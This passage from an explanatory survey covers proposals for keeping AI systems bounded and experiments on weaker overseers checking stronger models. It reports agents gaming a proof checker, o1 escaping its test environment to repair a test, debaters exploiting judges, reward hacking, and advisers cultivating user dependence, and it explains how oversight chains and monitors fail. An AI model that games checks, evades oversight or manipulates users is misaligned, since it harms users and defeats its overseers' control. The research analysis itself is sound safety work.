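The airline can also limit the agent's means of action by removing the refund tool, so that no customer can talk it into paying. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) explains that tools can turn a small failure of control into a real-world effect. The alternative is to trust the agent to recognise harmful actions itself. *AgentBoundary* (2026) tested this on 2,787 sets of related tasks, and no agent consistently both finished its authorised work and blocked hidden harm.

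Finally, developers can try to build a system that has no goals of its own. A route planner, for example, scores the possible routes and displays the best one, but it has no goal that depends on which route the driver takes. This limit would be the most valuable, since a system without goals has no reason to get around the other limits. It is also the hardest to check. An airline can check which tools its agent may use, but nobody can yet tell from a neural network's billions of parameters whether training has given it something like a goal.

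### Aguirre's scheme of autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are, rating them on autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). This is the constructive counterpart to his argument in *Control Inversion* that people could not control superintelligence. The initials spell AGI, a term he reserves for systems that combine all three at or above the level of the most capable people.

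The essay's chapter *Engineering the future* discusses an auction bot, a small language model and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A robotaxi is a useful fourth case.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction bidding bot | High: bids without asking | Low: only bids | Low |
| Small language model | Low: answers when asked | High: almost any topic | Low |
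| AlphaGo | Low: plays when set to play | Low: only Go | Superhuman at Go |
| Robotaxi | High: drives without a driver | Low: only drives | High at driving |

Aguirre considers systems that are high on only one property the least problematic. Systems that are high on two, such as the robotaxi, are more widely useful but riskier, and take major effort to manage. He wants governments to prevent the development of systems that are high on all three. The leading coding agents of late 2026 are already close to that, since they work for hours without supervision, handle a wide range of subjects and outperform most people at many of them.

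He calls everything short of the gate Tool AI, provided it stays under meaningful human control. He takes this to mean that people remain central to important decisions and that, wherever a system acts alone, its makers can guarantee the limits on what it does. A guarantee consists of the probability of a given failure and a reason to believe that figure. Makers of other safety-critical equipment already publish such figures. He hopes for mathematical proof for AI, for example that an off switch works, though engineers can so far prove such properties only for fairly short programs.

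The scheme explains why AlphaGo raises no concern about control, while a system with far less skill at Go might. But it measures how hard a system is to control, not how much harm it can do. A program that only designs nerve agents would score low on autonomy and generality but still be extremely dangerous if used maliciously. Aguirre accepts this, comparing a tool to a chainsaw and an uncontrollable system to a pet tiger. He gives no precise level at which autonomy or generality becomes "high", so companies could argue for a long time about which side of the gate a product is on.

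### Comprehensive AI services

In his report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described comprehensive AI services, an early alternative to the all-purpose agent. Many separate systems would each perform a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do nearly any task people wanted done, even though no single system could.

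A city that wants a bridge, for instance, might have one AI service propose designs, another calculate how each design bears its load, and a third estimate the costs. The council would compare the results and choose. Each service has a task and a limit on its time and computing power, and stops when it is finished. AI would still speed up AI research, but through a large research process involving many people and tools rather than through one system rewriting itself.

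The city gives up convenience, because it cannot tell an agent to fix its traffic problem and come back in a year. Somebody has to divide the work, pass results between services and decide what to do with them, which takes time and skill.

Safety here depends on the services staying separate. If one service exaggerates the strength of a design, a differently built service should catch it, unless the two cooperate against their users. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Other agents objected, tried to alert the conference's organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they could not punish the cheats or get the experimenters to step in, so the cheating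 continued. Mutual checking between AI systems may therefore work, but the checkers need a reliable way to reach someone who can act.

Limiting what each system can do also doesn't necessarily limit what a group of them can do. Genewein and colleagues think that very large groups of human-level systems might become superintelligent because of their numbers and how quickly they can share information, even if no member exceeds human level. They leave open which kinds of task this would work for. If a collection of services could do everything, and AI also coordinated them, the collection would have all three of Aguirre's properties.

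The existence of safe services also would not stop anyone from building an agent. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a short online commentary, quotes Drexler on concerns about agents: "their importance is assumed, not debated". It adds that anyone who can build a well-behaved general system can probably use the same methods to build a misaligned one. Drexler's model is best read as describing how people could get superhuman work done without a superhuman agent, which leaves open whether they would choose to.

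### Bounded AI

Bounded AI, a proposal from early 2025, assumes that people will neither slow AI down nor learn in time how to make an arbitrarily powerful system safe. It looks for systems that are strong enough to deliver much of what people hope to get from superintelligence, but too weak in other respects to cause a catastrophe. For example, a drug-discovery system needs to know a lot of chemistry but doesn't need political knowledge or skill at persuasion, so its developers could leave those out of its training.

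The proposal calls this region the "Goldilocks zone" of capabilities. Bales uses the phrase in an unrelated sense, for systems that might gain from dominating people. The idea that anything useful exists in the proposal's zone is a conjecture, and AlphaFold is the best evidence for it.

A Bounded AI is allowed to act, but only within one domain, unlike a tool that only answers questions. Before deploying it, its designers have to determine how large its effects can be inside and outside that domain, and how reliably people can interrupt it in each place. The less certain they are about the size of the effects, the stronger the evidence they need that they could stop the system in time. These requirements apply to the whole product, including any software that lets the model use tools or run for longer, because such additions can give a harmless model new abilities.

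One illustration, probably not meant entirely seriously, is a scientific AI that can read and write only Sumerian. A second AI translates its findings and passes on only texts about, say, medicine design. If the first AI escaped, it could not communicate with anyone or read a website, and it would leave obvious traces.

The method's main limitation is that it works only where people already understand the domain well enough to say what could go wrong. The proposal therefore excludes automating AI safety research, one of the jobs people would most like help with, though bounded systems might do parts of it that people can check. The method is also hard to apply in what the proposal calls high-risk domains, where the skills that do good are hard to separate from those that do damage. This category includes self-driving cars, medical research and psychotherapy, and few of the most valuable applications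 fall outside it.

Much also depends on whether AI systems will be strong in some abilities and weak in others, as they often were when the proposal appeared. OpenAI's model o1 could answer PhD-level science questions but could not play perfect noughts and crosses, even after an explanation of how to do it. The proposal's supporters admitted that this unevenness might not last, in which case developers would have to create it on purpose. That seems feasible for a system trained from scratch on proteins, but much less clearly so for one built on a general language model, which learns about persuasion and how to write clearly from the same text.

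### Scientist AI and the disinterested predictor

In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument that Scientist AI's central component would be safe.

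The Predictor proposal traces the danger to how developers train current systems. A model that learns to imitate human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and further training rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them. Both steps can produce a system that acts to influence the world when its developers only wanted it to answer questions. The Predictor differs in how it treats its data and in what its training rewards.

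Suppose a manufacturer claims on its website that a drug is safe. A language model learns to produce sentences like that one. In the Scientist AI design, the data would record that the company made this claim on this date, and the system would have to estimate separately whether the drug is safe. It would treat flattery, threats and sales talk as evidence about the people who produced them, and would not be trained to copy them. Only direct measurements, proofs and executed computations would count as facts from the start.

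The Predictor takes a question y and context x and returns a probability, Q(y | x). Training pushes this number towards the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability an ideal reasoner would give with the same prior beliefs and data. For difficult questions, a second component, the Explainer, suggests intermediate statements, which help in the way a proof sketch can make a mathematician more confident in a theorem. The Predictor then estimates whether those statements are true and averages over them.

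Crucially, training must never depend on what happens after the system gives an answer. If a forecast causes a bank run, the bank run does not affect the Predictor's score. Bengio and colleagues call such a system *disinterested* because it has no stake in the outcomes its predictions cause. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor also estimates how much releasing it would increase the probability of a specified harm. If the increase is above a set threshold, the system withholds the answer.

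The safety argument is that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To get a harmful plan past its own guardrail, the Predictor would have to underestimate the harm in a coordinated way across many questions. As a much simplified example, suppose it had to err in the required direction on 20 questions, with a one in ten chance of doing so on each. If the errors were independent, the chance of all 20 would be one in 10²⁰. Nothing in the training rewards this pattern, so it would have to arise by chance.

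Errors in neural networks often share a cause, which makes them far from independent. The actual proof is less crude than the example of 20 coin tosses, but it still assumes that dangerous Predictors are rare among those training could start from and that training does not concentrate on them. Bengio and colleagues give arguments for both assumptions. If the assumptions hold, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor.

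The safety result does not cover harm from honest mistakes or from people who misuse accurate answers. Safety also depends on the data, because even a perfect Predictor will not warn of a hazard if the data contain no sign of it. The paper lists the requirements for turning ordinary text into labelled claims but gives no finished algorithm for doing so. This is a large gap because the whole design depends on that step.

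By itself, the Predictor proposed by Bengio and colleagues can forecast, suggest hypotheses and help interpret experiments, but it cannot book the laboratory or run the experiment. They expect people to want systems that can act, too, and would put any agency in separate software that people can inspect, with the Predictor checking each proposed action. This makes the Predictor useful where AI agents are common, but its guarantee does not extend to an agent that somebody builds around it.

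### The case for specialised superhuman systems

These designs give up some capability for safety. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) think specialisation may not reduce capability. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they argue that generality is the wrong goal for AI. One of them is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI.

Goldfeder and colleagues begin by arguing that human intelligence is not general. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is bad at chess by the standards of an ordinary computer program, and seems brilliant only because other people are worse. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and they cannot perceive most of the tasks they can't do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objects that human brains are general in the sense that they could learn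 anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited resources, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialisation on the grounds that a system with finite resources does better when it spends them on fewer tasks. They rely partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best across all possible problems, and partly on experience with networks that learn several tasks at once, where progress on one can damage performance on another. Developers of large models often avoid this problem by sending each query to a specialised part of the network, which Goldfeder and colleagues regard as an admission that specialisation works. They conclude that tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry should go to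 separate AI systems.

The theorem supports this conclusion less than it seems to. It averages over every conceivable problem, including ones with no pattern, whereas the problems people care about have a lot in common. Skill at algebra helps with physics, and both help with engineering. Recent results also show how capable broad systems have become. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-built proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time, and a model that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

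Goldfeder and colleagues propose a goal they call *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, the ability to adapt so as to exceed people at any task people can do, and at useful tasks people can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns something new. A system with this ability wouldn't really be bounded. Aguirre counts adaptability as part of generality, so a machine that could quickly become superhuman at anything would come close to the limit he proposes. Even if the specialized systems it produced were bounded, the process that produced them would not be. Goldfeder and colleagues argue about performance and make no claim about safety, but they give supporters of limits a reason to think that a narrow system need not be second-rate at its job.

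### Why limits might not last

One objection to bounded systems is that even safe and capable ones have to compete. The best-known version was a reply to a 2012 suggestion by Holden Karnofsky, then a charity evaluator, that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. He said that both a tool and an agent calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool shows the result to a person while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can separate the calculation from the action in most software, so he argued that they could build very intelligent systems that only recommend actions.

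*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that people will pay for AI that acts for them rather than only advising them. For example, they would rather be driven somewhere than be told the best route. Human approval also takes up a larger share of the total time as the AI gets faster. Suppose an AI takes five minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes another five to approve it. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, the process still takes just over five minutes with the person and only three seconds without. High-frequency trading firms face this choice between speed and human approval every day. In 2012, a software fault at one of them, Knight Capital, lost over $400 million in less than an hour.

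A person working with an AI system may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where human players work with chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human errors such as clicking on the wrong square increasingly decided games.

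Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, decide how long to think about a problem, run an experiment or look something up, while a tool has only what people give it. A short proof shows that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and do whatever the tool does. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when acting doesn't help, and it doesn't show how large the advantage is, which depends on the task. The advantage may be slight for protein folding and is probably very large for running a research programme.

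A tool that makes plans may even recommend that it be allowed to carry them out. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for reaching a goal makes good use of all the user's resources, and the AI is one of the most powerful of these. A sufficiently capable planner would therefore often suggest that it carry out the plan itself, even if it had no desire for power, because it had correctly estimated what works.

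Genewein and colleagues reach a similar view from inside a leading AI company. They accept that high intelligence doesn't require agency in principle. But human feedback is slow and expensive in training and in use, which creates constant pressure to do without it. They expect the systems with the most impact to be fully autonomous. With less correction from people, such systems rely more on internal objectives, which may differ from what their makers intended. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book about the dangers of superintelligence, adds that developers may not get to choose how driven a model is, because training it to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. Its example is again o1, which escaped its test environment to repair a broken test.

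### What supporters of limits reply

Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little by holding off on superintelligence. He expects physicists, biologists and chemists with powerful tools to achieve most of the gains in physics and medicine. He admits that some cures would arrive later and considers this a real loss. But people can still build the more powerful systems once they know how to do so safely, and they may not get a second chance if they rush.

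Giving an AI system more freedom does not always make it more useful to the buyer. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) reports on a business system in regular use, in which the AI can only request actions from a published list, in a fixed format, and the company's own software carries them out. Versions with fewer restrictions failed more often and got no more done. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, similarly lists doubts about agents' reliability and security as a leading obstacle to their adoption. Firms therefore have a commercial reason to restrict what agents can access or change. They have much less reason to restrict how long agents work alone, since they would like to buy reliable agents that need no supervision.

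Another reply is that much of a modern model's ability comes from learning to predict a huge, fixed collection of text, which involves no action. The agent may be a fairly thin layer on top, and people could restrict that layer while keeping the model. This reply was stronger a few years ago. Genewein and colleagues note that training by trial and error in simulated tasks now plays a major role, so agency is increasingly part of the model itself.

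The most direct answer to an argument from competition is to change the rules. Aguirre proposes legal caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, along with strict liability for harm from systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence. Makers of more limited systems would get protection from that liability. These rules would add a cost to agents that does not exist in today's market. He thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

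Gwern concedes that law and the fear of disaster may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but insists that the pressure to adopt them will always be there. Aviation suggests that a limit can survive such pressure for a long time. Autopilots have done most of the flying for decades, yet regulators still require two pilots on large passenger jets. But all airlines face the same rule, and crashes are hard to hide. A country that capped its own AI would have to trust its rivals to do the same, and Genewein and colleagues call international agreement on such measures elusive and perhaps unrealistic. The economic case that limits won't last is therefore strong where nobody enforces them, but it is little help in predicting what happens to enforced limits.

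### A system that only gives advice

Even if the limits hold and the AI can do nothing except talk, there are old doubts about whether people's freedom to ignore it makes it the easiest kind to control. Genewein and colleagues point out that a question-answering system whose only aim is to predict well still has an incentive to make the world more predictable, or to lead its users towards easier questions. The mathematician Adam Oberman, one of Bengio's co-authors on the disinterested predictor, studies the more ordinary problem of what happens when people gradually stop checking the advice, in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026).

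His example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them. A year later he follows every turn and could not find the way alone. He still wants to go to the same places, and no single piece of advice harmed him.

The model tracks e, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. When e is 0.3, the person does as the adviser says 30% of the time and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. From one round of advice to the next, e changes like this:

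e(t+1) = (1 − d)·e(t) + h·(1 − e(t))

The first term is the reliance that remains from the previous round after a fraction d fades. The second is new reliance, where h measures how strongly a message builds dependence, for example through flattery. This effect applies only to the share of behaviour that does not yet follow the advice, so reliance grows quickly at first and more slowly as that share shrinks.

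If h = 0.1 and d = 0.02, a person who starts with no reliance has e = 0.10 after one round. In the second round, 2% of that fades, leaving 0.098, and a tenth of the remaining 0.90 is added, bringing e to 0.188. After ten rounds e is about 0.60, and it eventually levels off at h/(h + d), or about 0.83, where each round adds as much reliance as fades. If the adviser stopped building dependence after round ten, e would take about 34 rounds to fall by half.

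Oberman measures a person's power by what they can be sure of getting *whatever* the adviser says. Suppose a person chooses each day between a hard task they value, worth 1, and an easy one worth 0. Alone, they always pick the hard task. With reliance e, an adviser who favours the easy task can bring the average down to 1 − e, so at e = 0.60 the person can count on only 0.40. If a kind adviser recommended the hard task every time, the person would lose nothing in practice, but the guarantee would still be 0.40 because they could not resist if the adviser stopped being kind.

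### When it pays to cultivate reliance

Whether an adviser would try to raise e depends on its reward. Oberman assumes that the adviser is rewarded with the user's approval in each round, and that users who already defer to it approve more because they question it less. A message that builds dependence is slightly less helpful, so it lowers approval now but raises it later. The length of the relationship determines whether the later gain outweighs the initial loss.

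In his main example, reliance does not fade, and a dependence-building message lowers approval by 0.1 units in the round it is sent. If the user starts with no reliance, the message raises e by 0.01, which adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round. The adviser values each round 5% less than the one before. In a session of 15 rounds, the discounted gains from a message in the first round add up to 0.097 over the 14 later rounds. That is less than the 0.1 lost, so the best strategy is simply to be helpful. A 16th round brings the total to 0.102, which makes building dependence the better strategy. The adviser has the same reward and abilities in both cases, so a safety test made up of short conversations could miss the problem completely.

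The figure of 16 is specific to the example. If messages are ten times as effective, as in the calculation of e above, and the other numbers of the main example stay the same, cultivation benefits the adviser in sessions as short as three rounds. If sessions never end, the original adviser cultivates for 64 rounds, until the user follows it about 47% of the time, and then stops because continuing would no longer benefit it on balance. An adviser that gives more weight to the distant future stops later, and in the limit it takes over nearly all of the user's behaviour.

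### Which safeguards help

A single check before release does not help. An inspector could confirm that users ignore the adviser today and that no message can shift their behaviour by more than their current reliance allows. But the second condition is true by definition at every level of reliance, so the adviser meets it whether reliance is e = 0 or e = 0.9. In Oberman's view, having a person approve each piece of advice does not help either, because cultivation increases approval.

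One useful safeguard is a limit on reliance that the conversation cannot change. A hospital might require its doctors to decide 30% of cases without AI, which would keep reliance (e) at or below 0.7. This protects part of what people can guarantee for themselves, but the adviser still has a reason to build dependence up to the limit. A second safeguard is to reset the relationship regularly. If sessions are short enough, cultivating dependence is never worthwhile for the adviser. However, a reset does not prevent heavy reliance within a session, and a user who already trusts the system may follow it closely from the first message.

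The limit blocks good advice along with bad, and a reset destroys the memory that makes an assistant useful. Neither can undo what has already happened, such as the sale of a house on bad advice.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, people either obey the advice or ignore it, but real people also think about what it implies. A driver told to turn left may guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. The model therefore probably overstates the loss for someone who treats advice as information. The model also reduces trust to one number, although a person might follow an assistant blindly on tax and never on medicine.

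The account also leaves out other things that make it too favourable. It assumes that an adviser cannot change what people want. It also assumes that people's skills stay fixed, whereas the driver in the example has forgotten the way. Oberman acknowledges that neither a limit nor a reset would restore lost skills. He also describes a single relationship, but a whole society would have to set its limits through officials and voters who use the same advisers.

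The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated h or d for a real assistant in this model. The model also doesn't fit its opening example. In the main calculation, a purely helpful answer builds no reliance, so only an adviser that seeks approval causes trouble, but the driver stopped checking because the directions were good. If accuracy alone raises e, then a disinterested predictor of the kind Bengio and colleagues propose could make people dependent on it by being right nearly all the time, even though it would have no motive to do so.

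## Experiments on weaker overseers checking stronger AI

People can safely depend on a system that is nearly always right if somebody still catches its mistakes. Mistakes get harder to catch as the *capability gap*, the system's lead over its overseer at the task, widens. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system. In most experiments on it, a small AI model checks a larger one on tasks where the researchers already know the answers. The small model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems far more capable than themselves.

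### When checking is easier than producing

The hope behind scalable oversight is that many answers are easier to check than to find. For example, finding the prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check them with one multiplication.

This advantage shrinks or disappears when a wrong answer looks right until someone has examined all of it. A reviewer can show that a program has a bug by finding one input that makes it fail, but to show that it has none, she must rule out failure on every possible input, which can be harder than writing the program. Other answers, such as a plan for a new hospital, can take years to prove good or bad. A capable system that is deceiving its reviewer can also choose the kind of flaw she is least likely to notice.

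Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compared models' ability to solve problems with their ability to judge proposed answers, using programming-contest problems and logic puzzles about patterns in grids. The stronger models solved 60–74% of the problems when working alone and were right 76–91% of the time when judging whether a proposed answer was correct. Part of that difference arises because guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right but almost never solves a programming problem. The comparison also uses the same model for both tasks, whereas an overseer is weaker than the system it checks. In one of the paper's pairings, the judge solved only 12.5% of the puzzles on its own, while the model it was judging solved 62.5%.

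### Oversight as a game with ratings

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap widens. They treat oversight as a game between the overseer and the system it oversees, and give each player an Elo rating, as chess players have. If the overseer's rating is O and the system's is S, the overseer wins with probability

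p = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400)).

An overseer has a 50% chance of winning against an opponent with the same rating, about a 9% chance when 400 points behind, and about a 91% chance when 400 points ahead.

Each model has two ratings in each game, one as overseer and one as the system trying to escape oversight, because a model may be better at spotting lies than at telling them. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers to the same question.

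"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" predicts that a model's rating in an oversight game, plotted against its general ability, will form a rising line between two plateaus. On the lower plateau, the model is too weak to play the game at all, so a slight gain in ability doesn't change its rating. Above a certain level of ability, each further equal gain raises the rating by a fixed amount. The upper plateau begins where the model plays as well as possible, as in noughts and crosses, where two expert players always draw.

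A simple counting game showed roughly this shape. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who can land on 1, 6, 11 and 16 is certain to win, so a model that has worked this out cannot improve further. An upper plateau helps oversight if the supervised system reaches it, because making that system more intelligent then makes it no harder to oversee.

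### Results from four games

The main experiments used four games. Debate is the best known of these as a proposal for real oversight. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested it in 2018, on the theory that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose two AI systems disagree about whether a 300-page contract lets a tenant leave early. If one denies that there is a break clause and the other gives its page number, a judge can settle the question without reading the whole contract.

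In the version of debate that Engels and colleagues tested, two AI debaters argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and each can read all the earlier arguments. A third model, the overseer or judge, reads the transcript and chooses an answer, but cannot see any source text behind the question. The main results come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Judges with more general ability chose the right answer more often, while the debaters' ratings stayed flat as their general ability rose. This encouraging result suggests that more capable debaters are not automatically harder to judge. On one of the three other question sets, however, the judges' ratings also hardly rose with general ability.

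Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability:

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after reading both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
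| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate's figure is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time. Random play almost never wins the other three games. The estimates are also generous in assuming that the overseer can get help from whatever number of intermediate models works best.

The estimates for a 400-point gap come from extending fitted lines beyond the data, because the study's 14 models span only 274 points, from a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2 to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Oversight generally succeeds less often as the gap widens, but the rate of decline differs considerably between games. In every game except Backdoor Code, extra ability helped overseers more than it helped the systems they oversaw. In Backdoor Code, more capable attackers did better because more of their backdoors worked,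 not because the working ones were harder to spot. How developers set up the task may therefore matter as much as the size of the gap.

### A chain of overseers

People who cannot check an AI system far more capable than they are might still be able to check one that is slightly more capable. If that system passes, it could check a more capable one, and so on up to the system people want to use. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. Adding steps makes the capability gap at each step smaller, but every step has to succeed, because a bad system that passes its check would then check the next one.

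Take a general gap of 400 points between the first overseer and the final system, and suppose that each extra point of general ability adds one point to both kinds of game rating. Let D be the domain gap, meaning how far the final system's rating in the game exceeds the first overseer's. If the chain has n equal steps, the chance that all of them succeed is

P(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((D − 400 + 400/n)/400))]^n.

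Here D − 400 is the system's advantage over an overseer of the same general ability, and 400/n is the extra advantage it gets from being one step more capable.

When D = 0, an overseer has a 400-point lead over an equally able opponent. With two steps, each overseer faces a system 200 points more capable, which reduces the lead to 200 points and gives the overseer a 76% chance of winning. Both steps must succeed, so the overall chance is 0.76 × 0.76, or about 58%. When D = 400, neither side has a lead at equal ability, so an overseer facing a more capable system is always behind.

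| Number of steps | Task favours the overseer (D = 0) | Task favours neither side (D = 400) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 4 | 52% | 2% |

A chain can therefore help only when overseers already have an advantage. In the favourable case, two steps work better than one, but four work worse than two because there are more chances to fail. The best number of steps rises with the gap. On tasks that favour the overseer very strongly, it approaches 2.3 for every 400 points of general gap, or about nine for a gap of 1,500.

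Even 58% is far below what people accept from other dangerous technology. Engels and colleagues note that the United States requires aircraft to have a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per hour of flight. Oversight would also have to succeed repeatedly as developers build new systems. If each round had a 1% chance of failing, and one failure meant a permanent loss of control, the chance of keeping control would fall to about half after 69 rounds. With a 10% chance of failure per round, it would fall to about half after seven.

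These calculations assume that the steps are independent, although models with similar training may share the same flaws. The experiments tested only single steps, with no human overseers, and used models from early 2025 or before, which were much weaker than those of late 2026. The games were also artificial. Researchers told the models to deceive, the escape attempts were role-play with another AI as narrator, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The percentages are weak evidence of how well a real company's oversight would work, but the arithmetic of the chain applies to any scheme in which each AI checks the next.

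### When debate helps the judge

Results from debate experiments depend heavily on what the judge can see. In earlier studies, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge, and much less when the judge had all the information. Results also depend on what debate is compared with, usually *consultancy*, in which a single AI advises the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when researchers make this adviser defend the wrong answer half the time, judges are less accurate than they are with a debate. That is a harsh test of consultancy, because an honest assistant would argue for the answer it believes.

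Elasky and colleagues removed this handicap. One model proposed its own answer and defended it, and in the debate version a critic could agree or disagree. The judge, a weaker model, could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers, which matters in training because a model rewarded for bad reasoning learns to repeat it.

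In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims itself. Neither was true in the other two pairings. In one of those two, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of sampled correct verdicts without a critic but only 16–31% with one, so the critic seems to have made the judge less careful. Five pairings are too few to establish that debate depends on these two conditions, but a developer could test for both before relying on it. The method could also need little computation, because the critic's first message produced nearly all the benefit.

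Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on people in five experiments, collecting 507 judgments about unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the subject, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser who argued for an assigned answer produced no improvement.

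This is the best evidence so far that debate can correct people's mistakes, but 57.6% accuracy is not much better than guessing between two statements. Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3%. Debate had mixed results with weaker AI judges, which had less room to improve than the people did. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that may be due to chance. In panels of identical AI judges, an outnumbered judge gave in to the majority more often when it was right than when it was wrong. These failures matter even if debate works on people, because AI reviewers are the obvious way to check more work than people can read.

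Most of these experiments use debate to check finished answers. Developers would also like to use debate in training, so that models learn to be honest because dishonesty loses debates. Carro and colleagues describe two 2026 studies that tried something similar. In one, debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. In the other, training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

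### Advisers that try to settle their differences

Debaters who must win have a reason to be persuasive even when they are wrong. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told AI advisers to work out who was right rather than try to win. Each adviser looks for the *crux*, the premise or step that causes the disagreement, and then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The discussion ends when they agree or after five turns.

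The test used graduate-level multiple-choice questions on which two advisers disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were much weaker models that averaged 19.6% accuracy on their own. Their accuracy rose to 57.0% when they read two independent explanations, 49.2% after an ordinary debate, and 62.1% after the advisers tried to resolve their disagreement. Ordinary debate therefore helped the judges less than explanations written without any exchange.

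The judge contributed very little to the better result. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and a judge accepted their shared answer in 605 out of 607. Accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on whether the advisers had agreed on the correct answer. A judge who always trusted the more accurate adviser in each pair would have scored 64.6% on average, but would first have to know which adviser that was. One pair did slightly better than its stronger member alone, and the other did considerably worse.

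Jiang and colleagues assume the advisers are honest. Two advisers with the same blind spot, or a shared reason to mislead, could agree on a wrong answer, and the judge would almost certainly accept it. The method is a promising way to combine what several honest systems know, but it gives the weaker overseer little independent control over them.

### Training strong models on weaker models' labels

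Oversight can also happen during training, when a strong model learns from examples labelled by a weaker teacher. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from the much smaller GPT-2, and GPT-4 outperformed GPT-2 on a range of language tasks. If people could likewise train a system more capable than themselves without passing on all their mistakes, they would not need to recognise every right answer.

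*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains the improvement as weak supervision drawing out knowledge that the strong model already has. Suppose a small model labels film reviews as positive or negative but mistakes sarcasm for praise. A large model has already learned from its pretraining text what a negative review is. The imperfect labels are enough to indicate that the task is to separate positive reviews from negative ones, so the large model can recognise many of the sarcastic reviews that the small model got wrong.

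The method is less reassuring when the teacher's errors follow a pattern, because a strong student can learn the pattern too. If the teachers are people, the student might learn what people will believe instead of what is true, as in Christiano's first route to failure.

Several methods from 2026 try to make better use of weak teachers. *Trust Functions* (2026) estimates which of the teacher's labels are trustworthy before training, and *DC-W2S* (2026) selects among unreliable labels for steps of biological reasoning. Other recent methods, which *Allspark* (2026) reviews, pass on the changes a weak model underwent during its own training instead of its final answers. Some use a weak model to steer an unchanged strong model while it works. All of these can make weak supervision more effective, but researchers still need test questions with known answers to check whether they have succeeded.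 People would lack such questions when supervising a system that knows more than they do.

### Seventeen million lines that a computer could check

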